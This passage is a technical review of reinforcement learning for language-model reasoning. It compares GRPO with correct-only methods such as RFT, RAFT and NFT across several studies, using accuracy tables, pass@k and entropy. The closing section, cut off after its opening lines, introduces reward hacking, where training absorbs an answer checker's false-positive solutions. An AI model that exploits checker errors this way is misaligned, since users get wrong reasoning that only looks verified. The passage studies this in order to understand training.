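GRPO trains on fresher samples than one-round RFT, and it also uses incorrect responses. To separate the two effects, researchers need a method that resamples as often as GRPO but trains only on correct responses.

### An early comparison from DeepSeek

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, also tests online RFT, which trains only on correct responses sampled from the current model. In experiments with a 1.3-billion-parameter model on two benchmarks, online RFT did about as well as ordinary RFT early in training, because the current model still resembled the starting model and produced similar samples. Later in training, online RFT did clearly better than ordinary RFT, and GRPO did better than both.

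The gap between online RFT and GRPO can't be attributed solely to GRPO's use of incorrect responses, because the two methods also used different rewards. Online RFT used a rule that checked the final answer and gave every correct response the same weight. GRPO used a reward model trained on labels from that rule, so it could also favour one correct response over another. More detailed scores seem to have helped, since GRPO did better when the reward model scored individual steps than when it scored only the whole response.

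### Correct-only training within a point of GRPO

Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, gave both kinds of method the same answer checker. Their correct-only method is RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning), which runs RFT in short cycles:

1. Draw four responses to each of 1,024 problems from the current model.
2. Keep the correct ones.
3. Fine-tune the current model on them, then start again with new problems.

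RAFT makes several updates on each batch, so by the later updates the model differs slightly from the one that wrote the responses. A variant, RAFT++, corrects for this with the probability ratio and clipping that GRPO uses. Xiong and colleagues took their problems from Numina-Math, a collection of about 860,000 problems. The table gives average accuracy on three math tests. Reinforce is the method with a fixed reward of +1 or −1, and PPO is the older method that needs a second network.

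| Method | Responses used | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| Iterative DPO | pairs | 48.8% | not tested |
| RAFT | correct | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| PPO | both | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| Reinforce | both | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| RAFT++ | correct | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| GRPO | both | 56.3% | 28.4% |
| Reinforce-Rej | both | 56.4% | 28.5% |

RAFT++ achieved 99% of GRPO's improvement with Qwen and 95% with Llama. With Qwen, GRPO scored 4.0 points higher than plain RAFT, but 3.8 of those points come from the ratio and the clipping, so comparing only these two methods would overstate the value of incorrect responses. Both the ratio and the clipping are needed, because RAFT did worse with the ratio alone than without it. Xiong and colleagues report one score per method and don't measure how much repeated training runs would differ, so the order of the top three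 methods is uncertain.

RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO for about the first 100 cycles, then slowed down, and GRPO overtook it. Over the same period, entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, fell much faster under RAFT++ than under GRPO. A model with low entropy keeps writing similar solutions, so it rarely discovers new ones to learn from. The theory predicts this loss of variety for rewards alone.

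Raising the upper clipping limit can also help preserve entropy, without using incorrect responses. With the usual limit of 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.010 stops gaining once it reaches 0.012, which makes it hard for a rare but good token to become common. When Xiong and colleagues raised the upper limit to 0.28 for the Llama model, entropy stayed higher and RAFT++ improved in the later part of training.

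### Problems with no correct response

Reinforce uses every incorrect response, yet with Llama it scored below plain RAFT. To find out why, Xiong and colleagues changed it one part at a time and tracked accuracy on the training problems:

| Change to Reinforce | Result |
|---|---|
| Drop problems with only incorrect responses | largest improvement |
| Drop problems with only correct responses | little improvement |
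| Drop both (Reinforce-Rej) | slightly better again, with steadier entropy |
| Drop both and divide by the standard deviation | little further improvement |
| Subtract the group's average reward | no improvement, and the model moves further from its starting point |

With four samples per problem, groups without a correct response are common. Llama averaged 13% on the tests before training. If it solved every problem at that rate, 57% of groups would contain no correct response. Reinforce penalises all four responses in such a group at full strength, although penalties on hard problems provide little usable signal, as derived earlier.

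Xiong and colleagues conclude that GRPO's main advantage over Reinforce comes from ignoring problems where every sampled response is incorrect. But subtracting the group's average reward also ignores these problems, because four incorrect responses each score zero, and the variant that does only this didn't improve as it should have. GRPO differs from that variant only in dividing by the standard deviation, which made little difference elsewhere in the table, yet GRPO beat Reinforce by 4.2 points with Llama. The experiment shows that penalizing responses to these problems does harm, but it doesn't fully explain why GRPO works.

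Reinforce-Rej, the best method on average with both models, still penalises incorrect responses when their group also contains a correct one, so the results aren't a case against training on incorrect responses in general. Xiong and colleagues recommend Reinforce-Rej because it matches GRPO's accuracy while keeping the model closer to its starting point.

### Negative-aware fine-tuning

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *NFT*, reached a more favourable view of incorrect responses by adding them to RFT. Their method, negative-aware fine-tuning (NFT), starts from the fact that a model's responses to a problem are a mixture of correct and incorrect ones. If the model solves the problem with probability $r$, then

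$$\pi_{\text{old}} = r\,\pi^{+} + (1-r)\,\pi^{-}$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the model that generated the responses, $\pi^{+}$ is its distribution over correct responses, and $\pi^{-}$ is its distribution over incorrect ones. RFT trains the model towards $\pi^{+}$. Knowing $\pi_{\text{old}}$ and $r$, one can work out either distribution from the other, so incorrect responses also contain information about $\pi^{+}$. NFT uses this to define an implicit negative policy in terms of the model being trained, $\pi_\theta$:

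$$\pi_\theta^{-} = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}} - r\,\pi_\theta}{1-r}$$

NFT trains an implicit negative policy, $\pi_\theta^{-}$, to predict the incorrect responses, just as RFT trains the model to predict the correct ones. In the apple problem, $r$ is 0.375. Suppose response D, which ends in 13, has a probability of 8%, so its share among incorrect responses is 0.08/0.625, or 12.8%. At the start of training, $\pi_\theta^{-}$ gives D a probability of 8%, and this can reach 12.8% only if the trained model's probability for D drops to zero. NFT doesn't need a second network because it computes $\pi_\theta^{-}$ from the trained model and stored probabilities.

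Writing $R$ for the ratio of a response's current probability to its old one, the losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{correct}} = -\log R, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{incorrect}} = -\log \frac{1-rR}{1-r}$$

At the start, where $R$ is 1, a correct response gets an upward push of 1 and an incorrect response gets a downward push of $r/(1-r)$, which is 0.6 for the apple problem. This is the factor derived earlier for the value of an average incorrect response. NFT also multiplies both pushes by a weight for each problem. One weight that Chen and colleagues tested is $\sqrt{(1-r)/r}$, or 1.29 here, which makes the pushes +1.29 and −0.77, exactly GRPO's scores.

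Chen and colleagues prove that NFT and GRPO have the same gradient as long as the model being updated is the one that generated the responses. The gradients differ when a batch is reused for several updates, because GRPO drops a token once its probability has moved too far, while NFT changes the token's weight gradually. In practice, NFT applies the losses token by token and caps the penalty on incorrect responses. Without the cap, the penalty would keep growing as an incorrect response became more probable, which lowered accuracy.

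The experiments covered two starting models, with about 5,000 updates each on roughly 17,000 problems. All methods trained on fresh responses. DAPO is a variant of GRPO that replaces problems whose responses all have the same label and uses the higher clipping limit. The scores are averages over six math tests.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.6% | 29.6% |
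| RFT with fresh samples | 48.3% | 52.8% |
| Iterative DPO | 48.9% | not tested |
| GRPO | 49.5% | not tested |
| DAPO | 51.2% | 59.9% |
| NFT | 51.7% | 59.2% |

NFT led RFT by 3.4 points with the smaller model and by 6.4 with the larger one. Both methods used the same problems, software and general settings, which makes this one of the most closely matched comparisons for judging what incorrect responses add. The 3.4-point lead is less certain than the larger one because AMC 2023, one of the six tests, contributes almost 1.5 of those points, and RFT was ahead on AIME 2024. However, Chen and colleagues ran each method three or four times with the smaller model.

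They suggest that incorrect responses become more important as models grow, because a large model already retains correct solutions well and benefits more from training on its mistakes. But the smaller of their two models is specialized for mathematics and the larger is a general model, so the wider gap could come from the difference in size or in training.

Even with the larger model, training only on correct responses accounts for 78% of NFT's improvement. RFT gained 23.2 points over the starting model, and NFT gained 29.6. RFT's entropy fell during training while NFT's and DAPO's rose, in line with what Xiong and colleagues saw.

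On the one starting model both groups used, their GRPO results also differ less than their conclusions do. GRPO beat the best correct-only method by 0.2 points in one study and 1.2 in the other. The larger gaps came from NFT and DAPO, which would belong in the same category as GRPO under both groups' explanations.

### A registered comparison on 100 problems

Chaudhry found a gap of about ten points in an experiment with far fewer problems. The task was synthetic, so a program can generate any number of problems and compute each answer exactly. In one test problem, the model takes the integers from 3 to 51, keeps the even ones and then those divisible by 8, squares each number, reverses its digits, and reports the lower of the two middle values. The reversed squares in increasing order are 46, 61, 652, 675, 4032 and 4201, so the answer is 652.

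The model was Qwen3-4B-Base, with LoRA. Chaudhry sampled eight responses to each problem to measure its difficulty for this model, and built three training sets:

- **Easy:** 100 problems that the model solved at least six times out of eight.
- **Mixed:** 33 easy, 33 medium and 34 hard problems.
- **Curated:** the 73 mixed problems with at least one correct and one incorrect response.

The curated set tests the prediction that RFT would largely catch up with GRPO if trained only on problems with mixed results. Chaudhry recorded the prediction and the criteria for rejecting it before the first training run in September 2026. RFT was tuned over nine combinations of learning rate and training length for each set to avoid a weak baseline, while GRPO used a single recipe from earlier work.

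Each method ran three times on each set. The scores are greedy accuracy on 300 new problems, where the starting model scored 67.3%.

| Training set | RFT | GRPO | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 65.9% | 74.3% | 8.4 |
| Mixed | 69.6% | 78.8% | 9.2 |
| Curated | 66.9% | 77.8% | 10.9 |
| Curated, three rounds of RFT | 70.1% | 77.8% | 7.7 |

Contrary to the prediction, RFT scored 2.7 points lower when trained on the curated problems, the ones that give GRPO a training signal, than when trained on the full mixed set. Curation changed GRPO's score little, as expected if the other problems already gave it no signal. In the last 25 steps on the mixed set, every response received the same reward in 61 to 70% of GRPO's groups, so those groups contributed nothing to training.

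GRPO drew 19,200 responses for the curated set and RFT drew 14,016, although the registered plan called for equal budgets. The easy and mixed comparisons had equal budgets and similar gaps, so the extra responses can't explain the result. However, Chaudhry added those two comparisons after seeing the test scores.

The limit of 4,352 tokens per response put GRPO at a disadvantage. Its models wrote longer responses, and 3 to 9% of their test responses reached the limit and counted as wrong. Even if every cut-off RFT response had been correct and every cut-off GRPO response wrong, GRPO would still have led by 6.0 to 7.8 points. On a set of harder problems, the limit cut off up to half of GRPO's responses, and Chaudhry draws no conclusion from the results on that set.

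### What the controls rule out

Two other runs used GRPO's recipe on the mixed problems with different rewards. One assigned rewards by coin toss, and accuracy fell to 47.7%. The other rewarded any complete response that stated a final answer in the expected format, right or wrong, and accuracy was 63.7%. Frequent resampling and updating therefore don't raise greedy accuracy by themselves, though Chaudhry ran each control only once.

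The format reward did raise accuracy on randomly sampled responses, from 42.5% to 60.3%. One-round RFT reached only 51.2 to 54.4% on that measure, so its gain may come from formatting rather than better reasoning. On GSM8K, the format reward matched GRPO, with 93.2% against 92.7 to 93.3%.

Neither control gives the model information about which responses are correct. The controls show that correctness labels matter, but not whether the benefit comes from rewarding correct responses or penalising incorrect ones.

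### What the ten-point gap contains

Chaudhry doesn't attribute the gap to incorrect responses alone, because GRPO also had fresher samples, among other differences. Three rounds of RFT recovered 3.2 points of the 10.9-point gap, or about 30%. Part of that gain may come from additional training, and moving the same model to a different machine changed its score by up to 2.3 points. But three rounds are far fewer than GRPO's 300 draws, so fresh samples could account for more than 30% of the gap.

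On the curated set, GRPO's learning rate was also five times as high as RFT's. This difference is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because on the easy and mixed sets the search chose the same learning rate for RFT as GRPO used, and the gap was still more than eight points.

Problem difficulty probably matters more. Hard problems made up about a third of the problems that GRPO sampled, but supplied few of RFT's correct responses to the mixed set. The improvement was also on hard problems. On the 100 hardest test problems, the starting model scored 29.0%, RFT scored between 23.3% and 29.7%, and GRPO scored between 40.7% and 58.0%. Limiting the number of correct responses per problem, which Chaudhry suggests but did not test, might have closed part of the gap.

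RFT also hardly improved on the starting model, so the gap is about as large as GRPO's whole gain. Any explanation of the gap must account for why RFT improved so little here when RAFT more than doubled Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy. Incorrect responses can't explain the difference between RFT and RAFT, because neither method trains on them.

### Studies that vary only the incorrect responses

Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026), in *Aletheia*, compared GRPO with RAFT, which keeps fresh sampling and removes only the incorrect responses. They trained models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters for the same number of updates. The task was to read two to five programs and pick the one that passes all its tests, without running them.

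Training on incorrect responses improved the choice of the best program by a similar amount at every model size. It helped larger models more when ranking all the programs, and it kept their training stable. Fresh sampling, by contrast, had the largest effect on the smallest model. At 14 billion parameters, DPO on responses collected beforehand was competitive with GRPO and used less than a fifth of the compute.

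These results may not carry over fully to mathematics, where learning that one answer is wrong does not reveal the right one, as it does when there are only two programs to choose from.

*RL's Razor* (2025) varied both whether the samples were fresh and whether training used incorrect responses. With fresh samples, it compared GRPO, which uses incorrect responses, with a version of Reinforce with rewards of 1 for correct responses and 0 for incorrect ones, which therefore trains only on the correct ones. With fixed data, it compared SimPO on pairs of correct and incorrect responses with ordinary fine-tuning on correct responses. The two methods with fresh samples behaved alike, and so did the two with fixed data. Fresh samples gave higher accuracy on the new task with less change to the model. However, SimPO's incorrect responses came from an outside model, so the comparison provides little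 evidence about training on a model's own errors in a fixed dataset.

*Retaining by Doing* (2025) mainly studies forgetting, the loss of abilities that a model had before training, and traces it to stale samples. Fine-tuning on responses from the starting model caused severe forgetting, and resampling between rounds reduced it. Models trained with plain Reinforce, which lacks GRPO's group comparison, forgot as little as those trained with GRPO but learned the new task less well. Fresh samples may therefore be enough to protect old abilities but not to match GRPO on new ones.

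*Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (2026) combines stored solutions with fresh ones. It tested three stored solutions per problem, with none, one, two or all of them incorrect. Incorrect solutions were useful for contrast, but using only incorrect ones lowered performance. Each incorrect solution took the place of a correct one, so the experiment measures the effect of replacing correct solutions, not of adding incorrect ones. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) also finds both kinds necessary, with correct responses reinforcing known patterns and incorrect ones encouraging exploration.

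### How incorrect responses redirect an update

Responses A and E to the apple problem both begin with "4 × 3 = 12, then 20". As with preference pairs, the effects of rewarding A and penalising E should largely cancel out on this shared beginning, leaving most of the update on the choice between subtracting and adding.

In *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured the probability of every token before and after a GRPO update. Nearly half of the tokens moved against the sign of their response's score, so many tokens in correct responses became less likely and many in incorrect responses became more likely. These reversals largely stopped when they trained on correct responses alone.

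Two positions in the training text affect each other mainly when they hold the same token and the model was unsure of it in both. The effect is proportional to $(1-\pi_j)(1-\pi_k)$, where $\pi_j$ and $\pi_k$ are the token's probabilities at the two positions. This product is 0.25 if both probabilities are 0.5, but 0.0001 if both are 0.99. To check the formula, Cheng and colleagues removed such matching tokens from an update. This lowered the probability of the token under study in about 75% of cases, compared with about 50% when they removed random tokens.

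Correct-only updates mostly raised the probability of template and formatting tokens, which nearly every correct response contains. GRPO's updates put more weight on nouns, verbs and the connecting words of an argument. When the researchers completed solutions from tokens that GRPO had made more likely and from tokens it had made less likely, the first group led to a right answer more often.

This fits Chaudhry's results, where RFT taught the model to finish its responses and state an answer but not to solve more problems. It also suggests including all the responses to a problem in each update, with correct and incorrect ones balanced, so that the parts they share can cancel. Cheng and colleagues got better results this way.

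### Why the gaps differ

The studies fall into a rough order by how many problems they used and how often correct-only training drew new samples:

| Study and model | Problems | New samples for correct-only training | Correct only | Both kinds | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 860,000 | every cycle | 56.1% | 56.3% (GRPO) | 0.2 |
| Xiong and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B | 860,000 | every cycle | 27.6% | 28.4% (GRPO) | 0.8 |
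| Chen and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 17,000 | every cycle | 48.3% | 51.7% (NFT) | 3.4 |
| Chen and colleagues, Qwen2.5-32B | 17,000 | every cycle | 52.8% | 59.2% (NFT) | 6.4 |
| Chaudhry, Qwen3-4B | 73 | three rounds | 70.1% | 77.8% (GRPO) | 7.7 |
| Chaudhry, Qwen3-4B | 100 | once | 69.6% | 78.8% (GRPO) | 9.2 |

The tests and models differ, so the table can't show how much each factor contributes. But sampling frequency clearly explains part of the pattern, because frequent sampling lets correct-only training use responses from a model that has already improved.

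Fresh samples from the trained model are not always the best choice. In *On-Policy Distillation with Negative-Policy Rollouts* (Hwang, Han and colleagues, 2026), a stronger teacher model judged every token, without an answer checker. A student with 1.7 billion parameters averaged 48.3% on math tests after training on its own fresh responses, and 56.3% after training only on responses from a weaker model. Fresh samples may matter most when the only signal is whether the final answer is right.

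The number of problems may matter because it determines how often training returns to each one. Xiong and colleagues would have needed about 840 cycles to use all their problems once, while GRPO in Chaudhry's experiment trained on each mixed problem about 24 times. With correct-only training, each return to a problem may further narrow the range of solutions the model writes. However, this loss of variety does not require repetition, since RAFT++ slowed down after about 100 cycles, when it could have trained on at most an eighth of its problems.

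Longer training has a similar effect in the two studies with frequent sampling. GRPO overtook RAFT++ only late in training, and the gap between NFT and RFT widened as training went on. In a short run, training on incorrect responses can therefore appear to add almost no benefit.

Problem difficulty also complicates the comparison, because GRPO and RAFT weight correct responses differently. In a group of eight responses, RAFT gives the correct ones a total upward weight of 7 if seven are correct and 1 if only one is. GRPO gives them 2.65 in both cases, so it shifts training towards hard problems even without counting its penalties on incorrect responses. Chen and colleagues found that giving harder problems more weight improved accuracy, and a correct-only method can do the same. It can also draw more samples where they are most useful, as *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient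 Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) does for RAFT.

A simple change to Chaudhry's experiment would distinguish between these explanations. GRPO could run with the same 300 draws and positive scores, but with every negative score set to zero. If accuracy stayed near 78%, the ten-point gap would come from fresh samples and the weighting of hard problems. If it fell towards RFT's 67 to 70%, the incorrect responses would account for most of the gap.

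## One attempt or many: effects on accuracy and on diversity

Most comparisons of GRPO with correct-only training measure success on a single attempt. Methods that score almost the same on one attempt can differ widely in pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts.

### Two meanings of final accuracy

Success on one attempt, or pass@1, matters most to someone who asks a question once and uses the answer. Pass@k for a large k matters when a program can pick out the correct response, or when the responses go into another round of training. Pass@k is also the upper limit on the accuracy of best-of-k selection, because a reward model can't pick a correct solution that the policy never generated.

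Drawing exactly k responses and checking whether any is correct gives a noisy estimate. Researchers therefore draw a larger number n, count the c correct ones, and calculate the share of all possible choices of k responses that include at least one correct response:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

In the apple problem, three of the eight responses are correct, so pass@1 is 37.5%. There are 70 ways to choose four of the eight, and five of them contain only incorrect responses, so pass@4 is 1 − 5/70, or 93%. The score for a whole test is the average over its problems. When k equals n, only one choice is possible, so the estimate is as noisy as a single trial.

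A model can improve on one measure and get worse on the other. Suppose a model solves each problem in a test 30% of the time, and training changes this to 90% on half the problems and zero on the rest. Pass@1 rises from 30% to 45%, but pass@8 falls from 94% to 50%.

### Training on only one kind of response

Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 7,500 MATH problems with eight fresh responses per problem. One run updated the model only on correct responses and another only on incorrect ones, while PPO and GRPO used both. They tested each model by drawing 256 responses per problem at a temperature of 0.6. The last two columns are simple averages of the scores on MATH, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023.

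| Responses used in training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@8 | MATH, pass@256 | Three tests, pass@1 | Three tests, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (starting model) | 63.2% | 88.4% | 96.9% | 36.8% | 81.2% |
| correct only | 74.1% | 84.1% | 91.2% | 49.4% | 75.7% |
| incorrect only | 75.7% | 90.1% | 96.9% | 48.9% | 83.4% |
| both (PPO) | 76.6% | 89.6% | 96.3% | 49.0% | 79.0% |
| both (GRPO) | 76.3% | 88.4% | 95.5% | 49.4% | 81.0% |
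| both, with a tenth of the weight on correct ones | 76.6% | 90.2% | 96.7% | 49.7% | 83.6% |

The five trained models' average scores on one attempt (pass@1) are within a point of each other. With 256 attempts, the model trained only on correct responses scores 5.5 points below the starting model and 7.7 points below the model trained only on incorrect responses. The choice of training responses therefore appears to matter little if only pass@1 is measured.

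Zhu and colleagues write that the model trained only on correct responses scores below the starting model when k, the number of attempts, exceeds 8. In their results, it falls behind earlier on two of the tests, at four attempts on MATH and eight on AMC 2023. On AIME 2025 it falls behind at 16 attempts, and the two models then stay within a point of each other up to 128.

They also say that incorrect-only training improves on the starting model for every k. But on MATH the two models tie at 128 and 256 attempts, and on AMC 2023 both solve every problem within 256. At 256 attempts, the incorrect-only model leads only on AIME 2025, by 53.3% to 46.7%, a difference of two problems out of 30. The results show that incorrect-only training preserves the range of problems a model can solve, but offer little evidence that it extends it.

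Entropy followed the same pattern, falling quickly under correct-only training and staying close to the starting model's under incorrect-only training, with PPO and GRPO in between. Correct-only training also produced the largest share of training problems on which all eight responses were correct. The model's accuracy on new problems rose quickly at first and then levelled off, which suggests that it had overfitted to the solutions it found early.

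Part of incorrect-only training's lead over GRPO at many attempts may come from a difference in settings. Zhu and colleagues gave PPO and GRPO a small penalty for moving away from the starting model, but left it out of the correct-only and incorrect-only runs. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a penalty of the same strength in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* and found that it left GRPO's pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower. The penalty doesn't affect the comparison between correct-only and incorrect-only training, since neither used it.

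### A model with a hidden ability

The other model, Qwen3-4B, has a thinking mode, in which it reasons at length before answering, and a non-thinking mode. Zhu and colleagues trained and tested it in non-thinking mode, although they knew it could do better in thinking mode. In thinking mode, it scores 94.5% on MATH with one attempt and 97.8% with 64, without extra training.

Incorrect-only training raised non-thinking mode to 94.0% and 98.0%, compared with 93.9% and 98.2% for GRPO. Correct-only training gave no improvement and clearly lowered pass@k on MATH and AMC 2023. Zhu and colleagues explain that correct-only training reinforces the model's most common current behavior, here answering without long reasoning, and so suppresses its stronger underlying ability.

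This case is unusually favourable for penalties. As the theory section explained, a penalty returns probability to the alternatives the model already favoured, and Qwen3-4B had a very good alternative from its earlier training. Few models have a second, better mode to switch to.

### Reducing the weight on correct responses

Zhu and colleagues then combined the two kinds of training in a method called Weighted-REINFORCE, which keeps the full penalty on incorrect responses and multiplies the reward for correct ones by $\lambda = 0.1$:

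$$\mathcal{L} = -\lambda \sum_{y\ \text{correct}} \pi_\theta(y\mid x) + \sum_{y\ \text{incorrect}} \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

In the apple problem, the three correct responses together get a weight of 0.3 and the five incorrect ones a weight of 5. But if $P$ is the total probability of all correct responses, the loss equals $1 - (1+\lambda)P$, so with unlimited samples $\lambda$ would change only the size of the update, not its direction. Any benefit from $\lambda$ must arise because a real update uses only a small number of responses.

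The method (last row of the table above) scored slightly higher than incorrect-only training with one attempt and about the same with 256, where the differences on AIME 2025 and AMC 2023 are one problem each. Its advantage is clearer in long runs, where it stays stable and incorrect-only training declines.

A less extreme weight may work better. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* multiplied the weight on either correct or incorrect responses by 0.2, 0.5, 2 or 5 when training Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The results depended mostly on the ratio between the two weights and were best when correct responses had half the weight of incorrect ones. More weight on correct responses made accuracy on the training problems rise faster but lowered entropy and shortened the responses.

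Xu and colleagues trained on a fixed set of responses from a stronger teacher and got their best results with the opposite balance, weighting incorrect responses at 0.8 and correct ones at 1. Fresh sampling could explain the difference, since training on a fixed dataset keeps penalising responses that the model no longer writes. A teacher's correct solutions also contain reasoning that the student would rarely write, which makes them more useful for training than the student's own.

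### Other models and harder tasks

Zhu and colleagues tested only Qwen models. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* repeated the experiment on three models, using DAPO to train on both kinds of response:

- **Qwen2.5-Math-7B.** Either kind of response alone improved the model, but both together worked better. At 32 attempts, incorrect-only training was only level with DAPO.
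- **Qwen3-8B-Base.** Incorrect-only training made no steady progress, and the model eventually wrote garbled text. Correct-only training made accuracy drop sharply at first and then recover.
- **DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.** Training on either kind alone made the model worse, and only DAPO improved it steadily.

Penalties can produce garbled text like this when a model's alternatives are poor. Each penalty moves probability away from likely tokens, and without any reward for correct responses, some of that probability goes to tokens that make no sense.

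The study also counted short sequences of words in the responses. Training only on correct responses produced the largest share of sequences already seen in earlier correct responses, while training only on incorrect responses produced the largest share never seen before. The study interprets the new sequences as discovery of new reasoning, but garbled text would also count as new.

A penalty can increase or reduce variety, depending on how likely the penalised token was. Stronger penalties on likely tokens raised entropy, while stronger penalties on unlikely tokens lowered it. The second result matches the earlier three-token example, where penalising the rare "×" made the most likely token even more likely.

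Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, extended the comparison to Llama and to logic puzzles from SynLogic, a set of 35 kinds of computer-generated puzzle. They ran DAPO for 300 updates, left out either the incorrect or the correct responses when computing each update, and changed no other settings. This is close to the test that would explain the gap between RFT and GRPO in Chaudhry's experiment.

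| Model | Test | Before training | Correct only | Incorrect only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH-500 | 40.8% | 70.3% | 68.7% | 71.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MATH-500 | 32.5% | 35.7% | 36.9% | 38.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SynLogic | 1.5% | 24.8% | 1.5% | 42.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | SynLogic | 0.8% | 13.0% | 0.0% | 21.0% |

On the puzzles, training on incorrect responses alone did not help, but adding them to the correct ones raised Qwen's accuracy by 17.8 points, compared with 0.7 on MATH-500. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* offers a possible reason. It found that penalties in PPO and GRPO oppose the changes that rewards make, which may keep the model exploring for longer. Without rewards, the penalties have no such changes to oppose.

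Wu and colleagues conclude that incorrect-only training works only when a model is already good at a task, which they measure by its pass@k before training. Yet it raised Llama's MATH-500 score by 4.4 points, compared with 6.1 for DAPO, even though they class Llama as weak at mathematics. The starting success rate, $p$, fits the results in the table better than pass@k does. An average incorrect response gives $p/(1-p)$ times the push of a correct one, which is about 0.5 at Llama's initial 32.5% on MATH-500 and 0.015 at Qwen's 1.5% on the puzzles. These success rates come from test problems, so they only approximate the rates during training.

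Incorrect-only training also kept entropy high on the puzzles, where accuracy did not improve. High entropy alone is therefore not enough to show useful diversity. Wu and colleagues report no pass@k after training, so their experiment doesn't show whether the models could still solve more puzzles with many attempts.

### New problems solved, or known ones solved more reliably

Yue and colleagues asked whether reinforcement learning lets a model solve problems it could not solve before. They compared Qwen2.5 and Llama models before and after GRPO, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models solved more problems when given few attempts, but the starting models caught up and overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter starting model led by about nine points at 128 attempts.

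Before training, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once. After training, it solved 19 of those 23 and none of the other seven.

With so many attempts, a model could reach some right answers by luck. To check, Yue and colleagues read the accepted solutions to GSM8K problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. The untrained model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25, so luck explains little of the result on that test.

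They also followed one GRPO run on 2,000 competition problems from Omni-MATH and tested it on 821 others:

| Updates | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Most of the gain in pass@1 came in the first 150 updates, with little or no drop in pass@256. The next 300 updates raised pass@1 on Omni-MATH by 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.4. By then, the run had gone through its training problems about 29 times, so some of the loss may come from repetition. Yue and colleagues also compared six reinforcement learning algorithms, and the models trained with each one slightly exceeded the starting model's pass@256 on MATH-500. The drop in pass@256 therefore seems to depend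 on the length of training rather than follow automatically from reinforcement learning.

Lower entropy accounts for part of the narrowing. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the starting model's, pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the starting model's. Drawing 32 responses per problem in training instead of 8 also raised pass@128. The theory predicts this gain if rewarding a few sampled solutions makes the others less likely, but the 32-response run was also shorter.

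Pass@256 can fall even if a model hasn't completely lost an ability. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If training lowers the rate to 0.1%, the chance drops to 23%, and many such problems will look unsolvable.

All six algorithms train on both correct and incorrect responses, so using incorrect ones does not by itself prevent narrowing. Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that rewarding correct responses causes the narrowing and that penalizing incorrect ones limits it. The two groups agree that this training mainly draws out abilities a model already has. But Yue and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a stronger teacher's reasoning raised pass@k well above the starting model's at every k. They leave open whether much longer reinforcement learning could do the same, and *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize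 Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training with a curriculum can extend a model's abilities beyond those it started with.

Chaudhry measured the same trade-off for RFT and GRPO on synthetic counting problems. Single-response accuracy is based on 300 test problems, and the other two columns are based on the first 100 of them. Each range covers the results from the three training sets.

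| Training | Single responses | pass@8 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (starting model) | 42.5% | 80.3% | 98.0% |
| RFT, one round | 51.2–54.4% | 83.0–84.9% | 94.0–96.3% |
| RFT, three rounds | 58.5% | 85.6% | 96.7% |
| GRPO | 70.1–77.1% | 87.4–92.7% | 95.7–96.7% |

GRPO made the model far more reliable without increasing the number of problems it could solve in 64 attempts. However, the starting model had failed on only two of the 100 problems, so that number could have risen by at most two. The differences at 64 attempts are one to four problems, and Chaudhry treats GRPO's shortfall as within the uncertainty of a test this small.

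RFT lost barely more at 64 attempts than GRPO did, whereas Zhu and colleagues' model lost several points with correct-only training. One likely reason is that one-round RFT trains on a fixed and fairly varied set of 192 samples per problem, whereas online correct-only training keeps sampling from a model whose responses are becoming less varied. Chaudhry also tested at a temperature of 1.0 instead of 0.6, which would hide some loss of variety. If repeated sampling from the changing model is the main cause, discarding incorrect responses reduces diversity most in long online runs and much less in a single round of RFT.

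## Reward hacking and mislabelled solutions under each method

Training on an answer checker's labels also means training on its errors, which include false-positive solutions and right answers it rejects. A reward model adds errors of its own. The harm depends on whether a method trains the model to imitate a mislabelled solution, penalises it, or keeps generating similar ones.

### How often accepted solutions contain faulty reasoning

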